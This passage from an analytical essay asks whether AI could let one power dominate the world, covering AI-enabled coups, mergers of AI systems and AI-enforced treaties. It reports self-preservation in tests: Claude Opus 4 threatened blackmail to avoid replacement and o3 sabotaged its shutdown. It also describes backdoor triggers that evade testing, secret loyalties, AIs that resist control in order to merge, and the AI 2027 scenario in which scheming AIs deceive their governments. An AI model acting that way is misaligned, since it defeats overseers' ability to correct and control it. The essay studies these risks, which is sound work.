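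In the discussion of Dai's post, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that even loyal workers can find a large company's plans too complicated to understand. Dai replied that a conglomerate could run its divisions as separate companies and intervene only where coordination helped, and so do no worse than they would alone. But Shah also pointed out that divisions with a single owner no longer compete. If a country has only one chip producer, people may be able to learn its costs from good accounts but not that a rival could have halved them. Dai acknowledged that history gives reason for caution, since many Western intellectuals once expected on theoretical grounds that Soviet central planning would outperform markets.

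Shah expected antitrust laws to restrain companies, which would leave governments as the greater danger. He also doubted that competition would force countries to centralise, because an inefficient country doesn't go out of business. Dai replied that such a country would lose military strength and bargaining power as it fell behind.

How much it would lose depends on how much faster output grows than resources. Suppose two powers reinvest the same share of their output, and doubling a power's resources multiplies its output by 2<sup>1.1</sup>, or about 2.14. If the larger power starts with 1.5 times the smaller one's resources, it will have 2.3 times as much as the smaller one once the smaller one has doubled its resources ten times, and 5.6 times as much after twenty doublings. Ten doublings would take centuries at the recent pace of growth, but only a decade if economies doubled every year.

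However, two powers of equal size would gain equally if both could use AI to make coordination easier. Easier coordination widens the gap between powers only when one is already ahead.

### How well AI systems meet the conditions

Copies of an AI system are no more loyal than the original. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) cites tests in which AI systems resisted their operators. In one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 read emails implying that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. In another, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down. The situations were artificial, and neither system was capable enough to escape human control. But the results count against assuming perfect obedience, and developers still have no way to guarantee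 it in situations they haven't tested.

Copies of one AI system are also more likely than human officers to disobey all at once. Suppose 1,000 officers each have a 1% chance of joining a plot, and they decide independently. About ten will join, and almost certainly fewer than half. If 1,000 copies of one AI system have a 1% chance of sharing a flaw that makes them disobey, usually none will, but one time in a hundred they all will. A power that replaced its systems every year, with the same 1% risk each time, would have only a 37% chance of avoiding such a failure for a century. It could reduce the risk by using several unrelated systems, but these might have different goals, which would bring back some of the problems that Dai expects to disappear.

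Communication between AI systems also still takes time and computing power. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that a team of one lead agent and several assistants did 90% better than a single agent on the company's internal test of research tasks. Such teams used about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat, and the agents in early versions distracted one another with too many updates. The teams were better suited to research that could be divided into separate searches than to work in which every agent needed the same information. These agents mostly communicated in words. Exchanging internal states directly would be faster, but it is simplest between copies of the same model, and each copy would still have to process the conclusions it received.

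Distance matters little on Earth, where a signal through optical fibre can reach the far side of the planet in about a tenth of a second. A question and its answer take about 6 to 45 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars. For an AI system that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person, a 40-minute exchange would be like a four-week wait. A copy on Mars would have to make many decisions alone, and copies that learned from different experiences might gradually develop different goals.

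Organisations could still become much larger than they are today. In the table above, raising the reliability of each step from 95% to 99.9% makes a 50-step plan very likely to succeed and a 500-step plan possible. AI would probably raise the limit on size considerably but not remove it.

AI could also make secession harder, even if people in a province wanted independence as much as before. If the ruler's AI systems replaced provincial officials, those officials could no longer lead a revolt, and a government with automated factories and police would be less vulnerable to strikes.

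### Coups by a few people

Soldiers and officials who can disobey make it harder for anyone to seize power illegally. Davidson told Gultasli, in *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, that subordinates who can refuse or delay illegal orders spread power through a government. AI workers programmed for complete obedience would remove this check.

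The attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 shows how much a plot can depend on other people's cooperation. Hardliners put tanks on the streets, but members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Suppose a plot needs the support of five commanders, who decide independently and each have an even chance of agreeing. The chance that all five agree is about 3%. If one person controls an AI system that commands all five units, the plotters need only that person's support, and their chance rises to 50% if that person is as likely to agree as each commander was.

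Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe several ways this could happen in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to the leader rather than the law. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into a few models, and a government might later build its entire AI workforce from them. A small group could also keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan strategy, produce propaganda and find weaknesses in the constitution.

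Amadori and colleagues call the fastest kind of coup a "snap coup" and note that an engineer or a hacker could prepare one by inserting a backdoor. They doubt that a state that won an AI race could be sure of staying stable, especially a democracy.

Nobody has yet carried out a coup with military AI in place of a human army, so the case rests on reasoning about who could stop one. Governments could make such a coup harder by dividing control over military AI and training the systems to refuse illegal orders. Plotters would also run a serious risk, because they would have to trust their AI with enough force to defeat everyone else and would have no human army to stop it if it turned on them.

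A successful coup often leaves the number of powers unchanged. Catherine the Great overthrew her husband in 1762, and Russia remained one of Europe's great powers. Napoleon's coup in 1799 also left France as one power among several, but he then came close to dominating the continent.

The new ruler's aims can therefore matter more than the coup. Davidson, for example, expects domestic opposition to any attempt by the leading AI country to outgrow the rest of the world, but a small group that had seized power there could override it.

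A coup can change the number of powers at once by breaking up the state. The failed Soviet coup of 1991 weakened the central government so badly that the republics left within months, and the United States no longer had an equal. A long struggle for control could also tempt a rival to attack, especially if nobody knew who commanded the nuclear weapons.

Foreign powers could use the same methods. If one power planted a secret loyalty in another's military AI, it could take control without a battle, and the victim might still look independent. The danger is greater when several countries buy from one supplier. If three of five powers ran their armies on models from the same company, whoever tampered with those models could gain control of all three, leaving at most three independent powers instead of five.

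### Whether durable powers make a durable balance

AI-run administration could make states last longer even if their governments became easier to overthrow. Fewer provinces would break away, and a new ruler who seized the central AI system could inherit the state intact. That would protect a balance of power from losing a member through breakup, as the Cold War balance did when the Soviet Union dissolved.

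But internal collapse has also ended many periods of domination. Suppose a balance has a 0.2% chance each year of giving way to one dominant power, and a dominant power has the same chance of breaking up into several. The world would then spend half its time with several powers and half with one, roughly in line with the record of past state systems. If control took fewer resources, and this cut the yearly chance of a break-up to 0.02% but changed nothing else, the world would have several powers only 9% of the time. If it also halved the yearly chance of a balance ending, to 0.1%, the figure would still be only 17%.

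Better internal control would probably do more to prolong the rule of a single world power than to prolong a balance among several. A power that rules the world has no equal left to defeat it, so its rule would end mainly through internal failure, which better control helps prevent. A coup would usually replace its ruler without freeing anyone else. A balance can also end through conquest or unequal growth, and better control inside each power does little to stop either.

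The effect of easier control therefore depends on whether one power already dominates the others when it arrives. If several evenly matched powers existed at that point, and the yearly risk to their balance fell from 0.2% to 0.1%, their chance of keeping it for 500 years would rise from 37% to 61%. If one power already dominated, and its yearly risk of break-up fell from 0.2% to 0.02%, its expected rule would lengthen from 500 years to 5,000.

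## Why rival AI systems might merge into one

Powers can also disappear by agreeing to merge. Two companies that want to work together can either trade or merge. If they trade, they have to bargain over every deal and enforce the contracts, and they miss some good deals because each hides information from the other. If they merge, they avoid much of this but take on the agency costs of a larger organisation. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, argued that AI systems would face the same choice, and that merging would suit them far better than it suits companies.

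### Dai's argument

Suppose two AI systems each have a *utility function*, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that better serve its goals. They could agree to a *merger*, in which they build a third AI to replace them both. The new AI would maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, and they would transfer everything they own and know to it.

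AIs that merged would no longer have to keep bargaining with each other and enforcing their deals, as trading AIs must. They would only have to check, while building their successor, that it would pursue the agreed goals. Dai expects this to be much easier than finding out what program an existing AI is running. Unlike a merged company, the successor would have no staff with rival aims, so it would avoid agency costs. It could then merge with other AIs on similar terms, so any society of AIs might voluntarily turn itself into a singleton.

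AIs that could rewrite their own goals could merge without building anything. Each could keep its own hardware but adopt the same combined goal, which would leave them nothing to fight over. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) shows how to model two agents that maximise one shared utility function as a single agent making both decisions.

The argument assumes that trade would stay difficult. Two AIs that could verify a jointly built successor could probably also verify a treaty, and the easier treaties became, the less the AIs would gain by merging.

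In 2019 Dai drew two further conclusions in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*. The first is that AIs that could merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so they would have less reason to maintain the laws that protected humans. This weakens the economist Robin Hanson's hope that people could live among far more capable robots as retirees live in a foreign country, with few skills to offer but safe if the locals obey laws that protect property. Hanson wanted robots to use the same laws among themselves as with people.

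The second conclusion is that obedience to humans could put an AI at a disadvantage. If people can shut down or alter one AI but not another, the two probably can't merge, because whoever controlled the first could later change the terms of the merger. AIs that resisted human control might then combine while the obedient ones stayed apart.

Critics commenting on the post expected a slower change. They argued that current AI systems can't merge and that the ability to coordinate will probably improve gradually, giving people time to notice and respond. They added that earlier technologies had not overturned the long-run trends in how people settle conflicts, and that even very strong parties often lose less by going to court than by fighting. One commenter was less reassured and pointed out that European powers fought one another constantly yet divided Africa among themselves more or less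 peacefully. AIs might likewise stay separate and still leave humans out of their bargains.

### Turning the odds of war into weights

Before they merge, the parties have to agree on how much weight each one's goals will get. Neither would accept less than it could get by fighting. Suppose a war over 100 units of resources would split them 60/40 but destroy a fifth of everything, leaving the stronger side with 48 and the weaker with 32. A merger would save the 20 units that war would destroy. If the two sides share that saving equally, the stronger gets 58 and the weaker 42. But any division that gives the stronger side between 48 and 68 leaves both better off than war, so they could still argue about the exact figure.

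A merger would also provide the enforcement that ordinary bargains lack. If rivals drew lots instead of fighting, neither could trust the other to accept a loss, but a merged successor that already controlled both armies could carry out the result.

The successor needs weights that lead it to divide the resources 58/42. Whether such weights exist depends on how much each party values additional resources.

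| Weight on the stronger party's goals | Division if every unit is worth the same | Division if value rises with the square root of the amount |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0/100 | 31/69 |
| 50% | All divisions are equally good | 50/50 |
| 54% | 100/0 | 58/42 |
| 60% | 100/0 | 69/31 |

In the right-hand column, each party gains less from an extra unit the more it already has, so the successor gives some to both, and a weight of 54% produces the agreed division. In the middle column, no weight makes the successor prefer that division. At 50% it is indifferent between 58/42, 100/0 and every other division, because they all give the same weighted total. A slightly higher weight on one side makes it give that side everything.

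In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) found a similar problem less than two months after proposing the idea. One AI wants at least 60% of the accessible universe turned into paperclips, and another wants at least 60% turned into staples. Neither cares about anything short of its target, and they can't both succeed. Suppose a merged successor that gave both goals equal weight would have a 90% chance of reaching the paperclip target if it tried, but an 89% chance for the staple target. It would always choose paperclips, so the staple AI would refuse to merge.

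Both AIs might accept a coin toss between the two targets. But an agent that follows standard decision theory never prefers a coin toss between two outcomes to the better one, so a merged AI that followed it would skip the toss and make paperclips. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might be willing to merge only into an AI that the standard theory counts as irrational.

A proposal from later discussions avoids this by holding the lottery before anyone fixes the successor's goals. The parties bargain over the odds, draw the weights at random and build the result into the successor. In the war example, the successor would have a 58% chance of adopting the stronger party's goals outright and a 42% chance of adopting the weaker party's. The loser would want to back out, so both parties would have to give up control of their resources before the draw.

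The lottery is less reckless than it sounds, because where resources can be divided, only parties that don't mind risk need it. If the stronger party values resources at the square root of their amount, a certain 58 units is worth 7.6 to it, while a 58% chance of all 100 is worth only 5.8. It would reject the lottery, but fixed weights already give it what it wants. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) instead suggests adjusting the parties' utility functions very slightly so that the successor no longer faces a tie. Each party would lose a tiny amount by its original standards.

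### When the parties expect different futures

The parties may also disagree about facts. Dai's first proposal was to average their beliefs as well as their goals. The second post gives a case where this fails. Two AIs find a locked safe, and each attempt to open it costs $1. Its contents are worth 3 units to each AI, and the best other use of a dollar is worth 2. Each AI is 90% sure it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind.

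Acting separately, each AI expects 2.7 units from trying its combination, so it tries. A merged successor that averages their beliefs gives each combination a 45% chance, so it expects only 1.35 units from trying either one and leaves the safe alone. Both AIs can foresee this, so neither agrees to merge.

Averaging the parties' beliefs can also make a successor reject a plan that both parties favour. Suppose each party gains 10 if a project turns out as it predicts and loses 20 otherwise. They make opposite predictions, and each is 90% sure of its own. Each expects to gain 7, but a successor with their averaged beliefs expects each to lose 5. Economists call agreement for conflicting reasons *spurious unanimity*, and *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) traces an impossibility result about group decisions to it. The difficulty is old, and *When is it (im)possible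 to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) cites a 1979 paper by Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser on the impossibility of group decisions that combine beliefs and values separately. A government might reasonably overrule a spurious agreement, since somebody must be wrong, but a successor that would do so can't be formed by voluntary merger, because the parties would rather stay apart.

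Critch works out what a jointly owned machine must do if the parties are to leave no mutual gains unused. It has to judge each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs, and it has to change the weights as events unfold. If the starting weights are w<sub>1</sub> and w<sub>2</sub>, and the parties gave probabilities P<sub>1</sub> and P<sub>2</sub> to what the machine has since observed, the weights move to the ratio

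w<sub>1</sub>P<sub>1</sub> : w<sub>2</sub>P<sub>2</sub>.

Whoever predicted better gains influence over the machine's goals as well as its forecasts.

In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, half is worth 20 and none is worth 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives Alice everything when it sees red and Bob everything when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27.

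No robot with fixed weights can give both of them that. With equal weights, it always splits the cake, because two halves are worth 40 in total and a whole cake is worth 30. Shifting weights in effect let the two bet on the cake's colour. If the cake is red, the ratio moves from 1:1 to 9:1 in Alice's favour, and the robot gives her all of it.

These shifts can add up. Suppose two powers merge with equal weights, and each year the first gave a 60% probability to what happened while the second gave 50%. The first power's weight would rise to 86% after ten years and 97% after twenty. By then, the merged system would serve the first power almost entirely. Both powers would have accepted this arrangement at the start because each expected to be the better forecaster. They could agree to limit the shifts, but each would then be giving up bets that it expected to win.

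Critch's paper and a later version, *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), both prove that the weights never change if the parties hold the same beliefs. AI systems that pooled all their evidence might come close to holding the same beliefs. But they could still disagree if they started from different assumptions, and they might not want to share the evidence, which would often include military secrets. Critch assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have already learned what they can from them. If Bob has seen something that Alice hasn't, she might do better to offer him a larger weight in return for the information.

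As in other bargaining, both parties have reasons to exaggerate their strength. If the stronger side in the war example convinced its rival that a war would split resources 70/30, it would get 66 instead of 58 after an equal split of the saving. It could get the same result honestly by building more weapons, so the prospect of a merger could start an arms race.

### What could prevent a merger

Developers train today's AI systems on examples rather than writing a utility function into them, and whatever goals result may be impossible to separate from the rest of the neural network. One reply from the 2019 discussion is that two AIs could merge just by finding the parts of their networks that evaluate outcomes and training a successor on a weighted average of those parts' outputs. The AIs would still need to put the outputs on a common scale. If one network scored outcomes from 0 to 1 and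 the other from 0 to 1,000, equal weights would leave the first with almost no influence.

Another reply is that AIs could negotiate over a successor's values without precise formulas for their own. Separable goals might also become more common if AIs with them could merge and outcompete the rest. Such competition would favour AIs with simple goals, such as making paperclips, over those with goals as complicated as human ones. This second reply assumes that AIs with separable goals would be about as capable as the others, which nobody has shown.

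Each side must also be able to trust the successor. AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, describes how the United States and China might manage this. Their superintelligent AIs jointly design a new one, called Consensus-1, and the two countries replace their old systems with it step by step under inspection. If each country has 100 units of computing power and has replaced 30% of it, a country that broke the deal would have 70 units. It would face the other country's 100 units and the 30 of its own that already run the new AI. Cheating therefore becomes riskier as the replacement proceeds, and the new systems would also search for hidden data centres.

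The case for merging holds only if the new AI does what both sides intended. AI 2027 treats building such a system as impossible today but easy once people know how to control AIs much more capable than themselves. An undetected flaw would be worse than a broken treaty, because neither side would have anything to fall back on.

Dai raised another difficulty in 2008. AIs that can't build a joint successor might instead rewrite their own goals and have a trusted third party confirm that everyone had done so. This works while there are several groups, but when only two remain, there is no third party to check them. The process could therefore end with two large powers, still a multipolar outcome. Two AIs that could watch each other build a successor might not need a third party, although neither could be sure that the other had surrendered everything.

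A party may also prefer to wait. Suppose the weaker side in the war example expects to match the stronger side within a year. A war would then leave each side with 40, and splitting the saving equally would bring each to 50, so the weaker side would get 8 units more than by merging now. But the stronger side could attack in the meantime and leave it with 32. If the stronger side expected to fall behind 40/60, a later merger would give it only 42, so it would do better to fight now and get 48.

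The two could still merge immediately at 50/50, which would be better for both than a war today. A rising power can't credibly promise to honour such a division once it is stronger, but a successor that had absorbed both powers would have no reason to break it. A merger could therefore solve the commitment problem that makes power shifts dangerous, if the AIs could complete it before the shift. Waiting makes sense only for a power that is safe from attack, for instance because it has nuclear weapons.

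The people in charge may refuse to let their AIs merge. A government that let its AI merge with a rival's would be handing its army and economy to a system it could never recall. While humans keep control, this is probably the strongest obstacle to a merger, and better technology wouldn't remove it. The power to refuse protects people less if they misunderstand what they are approving. In AI 2027, the public believes Consensus-1 wants both America and China to flourish, but the AIs have built it to serve a compromise between their own goals, and it later kills nearly everyone.

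The AIs might also stop short of a full merger. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), three AIs keep their separate goals and divide space 50/25/25. They build a fourth AI to enforce the division, though they are not entirely sure that it has the goals they intended.

### How a merger differs from a political union

States have often joined without becoming a single agent. Isabella of Castile and Ferdinand of Aragon married in 1469, and their grandson Charles took both crowns in 1516. He was a joint successor of a sort, but nobody had designed him to pursue a weighted average of the two kingdoms' interests. Castile and Aragon kept separate laws and parliaments for nearly two more centuries, and Catalonia, part of the Crown of Aragon, revolted in 1640.

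States that form a union keep their own people, officials and loyalties, so they go on bargaining after they unite. The European Union's governments negotiate a new long-term budget about every seven years. Members can also try to leave. Norway ended its union with Sweden peacefully in 1905, while eleven American states tried to secede in 1860 and 1861 and lost a civil war. In the merger that Dai describes, the original AIs hand over everything, so none remains to demand better terms or leave.

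An AI that wants only paperclips loses nothing if a successor makes them instead. But a government usually wants to keep governing, and its citizens may value independence for its own sake. A successor could not fully compensate them for losing these, however much weight it gave their other goals, so many states would reject a merger even on generous terms. An AI trained to preserve itself might object for the same reason.

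A complete merger of rival AI systems probably could not be undone, whereas a union that breaks up can restore a balance of power. Even a small chance of merging each year would therefore add up over a long period.

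## Permanent treaties enforced by AI systems

Governments that refused to merge their AI systems could still use AI to hold one another to an agreement. Each would keep its territory, laws and leaders, and give up only the ability to break certain promises. Ordinary treaties don't remove that ability. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 fixed the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan in a ratio of about 5:5:3. Japan's leaders came to resent their share, gave notice of withdrawal at the end of 1934, and from 1937 could build without treaty limits. The other signatories could respond only by building more ships.

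### How AI systems could enforce a text

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, gives the most detailed design for an institution that could follow the same rules for millions of years. AI systems need no successors, who might interpret the rules differently. Computers can detect and correct errors in stored data, so an exact copy of an AI could last as long as something maintained the hardware. If copies were kept in many places, some would survive any local disaster.

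MacAskill's essay for Forethought condenses the design into four steps for a world power that wants to preserve a constitution. First, the power trains an AI to understand the constitution and have the goal of enforcing it. Second, it gives that AI the means to enforce it, for instance by building every military and police AI to obey the constitution and accept the first AI's rulings. Third, it stores copies of the AI in several places. Fourth, it occasionally restarts the original version to check that systems that have learned on the job still have their original goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means.

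The checks are needed because a working AI has to keep learning, and learning could change its goals. For an important decision, Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting many copies of the original AI and briefing each one separately, with the evidence in a different order. The copies would then compare their conclusions. If nine copies each had an independent 10% chance of error, a majority would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time, but a vote can't remove a mistake that all the copies share.

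Two countries could enforce a treaty the same way if both built all their military and police AIs to obey it. This would solve the commitment problem, because the AIs would refuse an order to invade and neither country would have to trust the other's leaders. MacAskill adds that such a treaty could be worth signing even if it weren't permanent.

The design is harder to use between rivals than within one dominant institution. Finnveden and colleagues assume that the institution can rely on slow, heavily tested AI because it can ban better AI. Treaty partners can enforce such a ban only if they also control everyone else. Otherwise they would have to keep up with outsiders and repeat the checks for every upgrade.

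### What the parties would have to check

Each side would first need to know what goals the enforcing AI had learned. The two could train it together and monitor each other's work, but testing the result would not be enough. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an AI could behave well except when it received an input that its testers can't produce, such as the factors of a very large number. A government that had secretly trained the AI to respond to such a trigger could save the factors until it wanted to attack.

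To rule this out, inspectors would have to read the AI's goals from its network. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a forum post on how AI systems might make believable promises, doubts that even a much more capable system could always do so. It notes that scientists have mapped the 302 neurons of a small worm and still mostly can't explain its behaviour. One commenter replied that the map shows which neurons connect but not how strongly, whereas the owner of an AI can hand over every number in its network.

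The parties would also have to account for copies of older systems, which might not obey the treaty. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes verified deletion as an unsolved problem. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive, and ordinary training leaves copies on many chips. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. A treaty signed before dangerous systems exist could therefore focus on large data centres, while a later one would also have to cover small clusters.

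Hidden computing power is a related problem. Governments might stockpile chips before signing, or keep them in military sites that inspectors can't enter. Better algorithms would make a hidden stockpile more useful every year, because they reduce the computing power needed for a given ability. According to Barnett, estimates of that reduction range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. A secret cluster with a hundredth of the power needed to train a dangerous model today would become large enough in about four years at the slower rate, and in a little over one year at the faster rate. The parties could try to slow this progress by restricting research, but they would then have to monitor researchers too, and AI systems that did the research would be much harder to monitor.

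New chips are easier to track than old ones because a handful of factories make nearly all advanced chips. Weapons factories are more numerous and easier to disguise than chip factories. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. If a treaty relied on military AIs that refused to attack, a country could defeat it by secretly making simple drones without that restriction.

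Inspections can work between enemies. Barnett notes that under the START treaties the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of their nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. Data centres are harder to monitor than missiles, which are large and have only one purpose. A data centre can switch from running hospital records to training a weapons system within a day, so inspectors have to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are.

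### Putting the rules on the chips

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose building this checking into the hardware. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which can monitor everything going in and out. For example, the guarantee processor could sign a statement that a training run stayed below an agreed size, without revealing anything else about the run. If anyone tampered with the enclosure, the guarantee processor would erase the secret key that makes its signatures believable, and it could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

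The guarantee processor could also block forbidden computations. A group of states would agree on the rules and sign them jointly, and each chip would stop working unless it received a newly signed update every few months. States that distrusted one another's engineers could each supply a processor for every device, and the device would lock if the processors gave different results.

*Part III* of the same series (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how an international body could check the factories. If it examined one finished device in a thousand, chosen at random, it would have a 63% chance of catching at least one from a batch of 1,000 doctored chips. The chance would be over 99% for a batch of 5,000, but only about 10% for a batch of 100. Sampling would therefore work best against large-scale cheating. This is a serious limitation, because a single doctored chip might be enough to smuggle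 a powerful model out of the controlled system.

A government could also claim that some of its chips had been lost and move them to a secret site. If each chip needed a regularly renewed licence, the other parties could refuse to renew licences for the missing chips. This would work only if the seals could resist months of attack in a well-equipped government laboratory.

Aarne and Petrie want the hardware to support two kinds of assurance. One is a *balance-of-power guarantee* that no state will get far ahead of the others. The parties might limit the size of models or the total number of chips, or give each bloc a veto over the largest training runs. Even under limits on computing power, a country could gain by inventing better algorithms, which would be easier with more chips. The leader could instead share its best models by running them on sealed chips in other countries. The recipients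 could use a model privately and the leader could not take it back, but nobody could copy it or remove its safeguards.

A *sovereignty guarantee* promises only that the leader's AI will not threaten other states' independence. The leader could grow as fast as it liked, but would have to avoid technologies that undermined nuclear deterrents, such as highly effective missile defence. It might also train its military AIs to refuse to attack. Aarne and Petrie call this idea one of the most speculative in their report, partly because a strike on an enemy's missile sites can count as defence.

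Leading states would rather promise sovereignty than a balance of power, because they would give up much less. Lagging states would be wise to hold out for a balance of power while they still had some leverage. Nobody can list in advance every invention that might defeat a nuclear deterrent, and by the time an unexpected one appeared, a state that had accepted a sovereignty guarantee might be too weak to object.

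### What exists in 2026

No two states have yet had AI systems enforce a treaty between them, though some of the hardware this would require exists in simpler forms. Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that commercial AI chips could already encrypt their work and verify some facts about it, but not for jobs spread across several chips. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would support such jobs. This level of security protects a customer's data from thieves, but a treaty would need chips that could resist the government that owned them. Barnett reported in 2026 that chip monitoring had not advanced beyond prototypes and demonstrations. If states had to restrain AI before such monitoring was ready, they might have to switch off their chips and let rival inspectors confirm that the power was off.

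Political agreement is further away than the hardware. *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, a Washington Examiner opinion article written before Xi Jinping's planned visit to Washington in September 2026, reported that Xi had expressed interest in a joint effort on AI governance. It urged Donald Trump to use the visit to secure a strong agreement. Being interested in joint governance is still far from letting foreign inspectors into military data centres, which Barnett thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept today. They might accept inspections if they came to see them as the only way to avoid a catastrophe.

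Many proposals would have to solve the same verification problems. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) described a plan from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to delay superintelligence until at least 2040 by slowing AI research. A rival that cheated for even part of those 14 years could gain a large lead, so each government would want strong evidence that the others were complying.

### The treaty in AI 2027

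A treaty can hold and still be a disaster for the people who wanted it. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the United States and China adopt a jointly designed AI called Consensus-1 and never fight afterward. But the robot economy grows until it needs the land that people live on, and in 2030 Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

The real danger to each government in this story is that its own AI is bargaining for itself, but each worries instead about being cheated by the other. The governments can't discover this independently because they rely on the same AIs to negotiate the treaty, design the successor and judge whether it is safe. Better hardware wouldn't have helped, because sealed chips that ran only the agreed system would have prevented people from switching to another one after they discovered the mistake.

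The scenario assumes that both AIs are disloyal. If each independently had a 20% chance of being disloyal, there would be only a 4% chance that both were, and an honest AI might expose a dishonest one. But the risks might not be independent, because rival developers use similar training methods and, in the scenario, China has stolen one of the American models.

The scenario ends differently if, before the negotiations, the American developer slows down, discovers that its AI is scheming, and replaces it with more transparent systems. In that ending, the countries eventually join a federal world government, and people go on to settle the solar system. A government that wanted an AI-enforced treaty would therefore first have to make sure it could trust its own AI, and a close race may not leave enough time for that.

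### Fixed shares and rules for revision

Even a faithful enforcer has to deal with shifts in the parties' relative strength. Suppose a treaty gives two powers 50 units of resources each, and a fight over all 100 would destroy a fifth of them. At even odds, each power could expect 40 from fighting, so both prefer the treaty. If one power's chance of winning later rises to 75%, it could expect 60 from fighting and would want to leave. A new division that gave it between 60 and 80 would satisfy both sides.

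A treaty that allowed such revisions would still give each power a reason to keep arming, to strengthen its bargaining position. Basing the shares on population or economic output would be less dangerous, but a government could still gain by raising whichever measure the treaty used.

Fixed shares avoid this competition only if something keeps the stronger side from leaving. The treaty could hold the parties' relative strength constant, as a balance-of-power guarantee tries to do. Or it could put so many of the weapons under AIs loyal to the treaty that economic strength no longer helped a country win a war. In the example, the original 50/50 split would hold again if such enforcement lowered the stronger side's chance of winning to below 62.5%.

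Cases that nobody foresaw are harder. In 1494 Spain and Portugal divided the lands outside Europe along a line through the Atlantic, without deciding where the line would run on the far side of the globe. Ships sailing for Spain reached the Moluccas, the spice islands of eastern Indonesia, in 1521, and both countries claimed them. The dispute ended in 1529, when Spain gave up its claim for 350,000 ducats. An AI judge preserved from 1494 could not have settled the dispute by reporting what the negotiators meant, because they had no intentions about the Moluccas.

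If restarted copies of the original AI can't agree on a new case, Finnveden and colleagues suggest choosing an option that is imperfect but clearly not disastrous. An institution that was very afraid of change could also stop the research that raises such questions. These approaches might suit a single institution, but in a treaty every ruling may help one party at the other's expense. Rivals would probably do better to agree on a procedure for new cases than to rely on an old text.

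Aarne and Petrie consider several procedures for changing rules that chips enforce. If every major state has to sign each change, none can use the rules against another, but any of them can block an urgent change. If each signatory had an independent 90% chance of accepting such a change, all of them would accept it 81% of the time with two signatories, 59% with five and 35% with ten. Majority voting would be quicker, but a majority could write rules that slowed down one member's chips, so powerful states would probably insist on a veto.

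Updates that expire create another danger. If chips stop when signatories can't agree on the next update, any signatory can threaten to shut down everyone's computing. A state that had secretly found a way around the rules would gain the most from doing so. The treaty could let a majority extend the old rules, but with three signatories, two could then threaten the third. If one signature were enough for an extension, a state could publicly accept stricter rules while secretly keeping the old ones running in some of its data centres.

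Aarne and Petrie also consider a *ratchet*, under which rules can only become more permissive. States might accept very strict rules after a serious accident if they knew the rules could never get stricter. But the parties would have no way to respond to a new danger, which makes a ratchet a poor choice for a treaty meant to last for centuries.

### When breaking out would pay

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when a party would cheat. Two blocs have a treaty worth 1 to each. If one breaks it, the other stops complying as soon as it finds out, and they race for dominance. Winning the race is worth *W*, and losing it is worth nothing. The race has a probability *d* of ending in a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. If the first bloc to cheat would otherwise win with probability *p*, it gains by cheating when

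W(1 − d)p > 1.

The table shows how high its chance of winning has to be.

| Value of winning, compared with the treaty | 10% risk of catastrophe | 30% risk | 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 74% | 95% | Never cheats |
| 2 times | 56% | 71% | Never cheats |
| 3 times | 37% | 48% | 67% |

Aarne and Petrie think that winning might be worth at most one and a half times as much as the treaty, and that cheating would carry at least a 10% risk of catastrophe. A bloc would then need better than a 74% chance of winning to make cheating worthwhile, and good inspections could probably keep its chances below that. But a power that valued every unit of resources equally, and received half the world under the treaty, would value winning twice as much as the treaty. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, it would cheat if its chance of winning exceeded 56%. If the treaty gave it only a third of the world,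 a 50% chance would be enough, even at a 30% risk.

Treating defeat as no better than a catastrophe also overstates the treaty's security, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. Suppose defeat is worth half as much as the treaty, because the loser's people survive and live reasonably well. With *W* at 1.5 and a 10% risk of catastrophe, the chance of winning needed to make breaking the treaty worthwhile falls from 74% to 61%.

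Whether a treaty can be enforced depends heavily on how long a violator must keep a secret project hidden. If inspectors have a 30% chance each year of finding the project, it has a 17% chance of going undetected if it takes five years, but a 70% chance if it takes one. AI that speeds up research and construction would therefore make violations harder to catch unless it also improved inspections enough to compensate.

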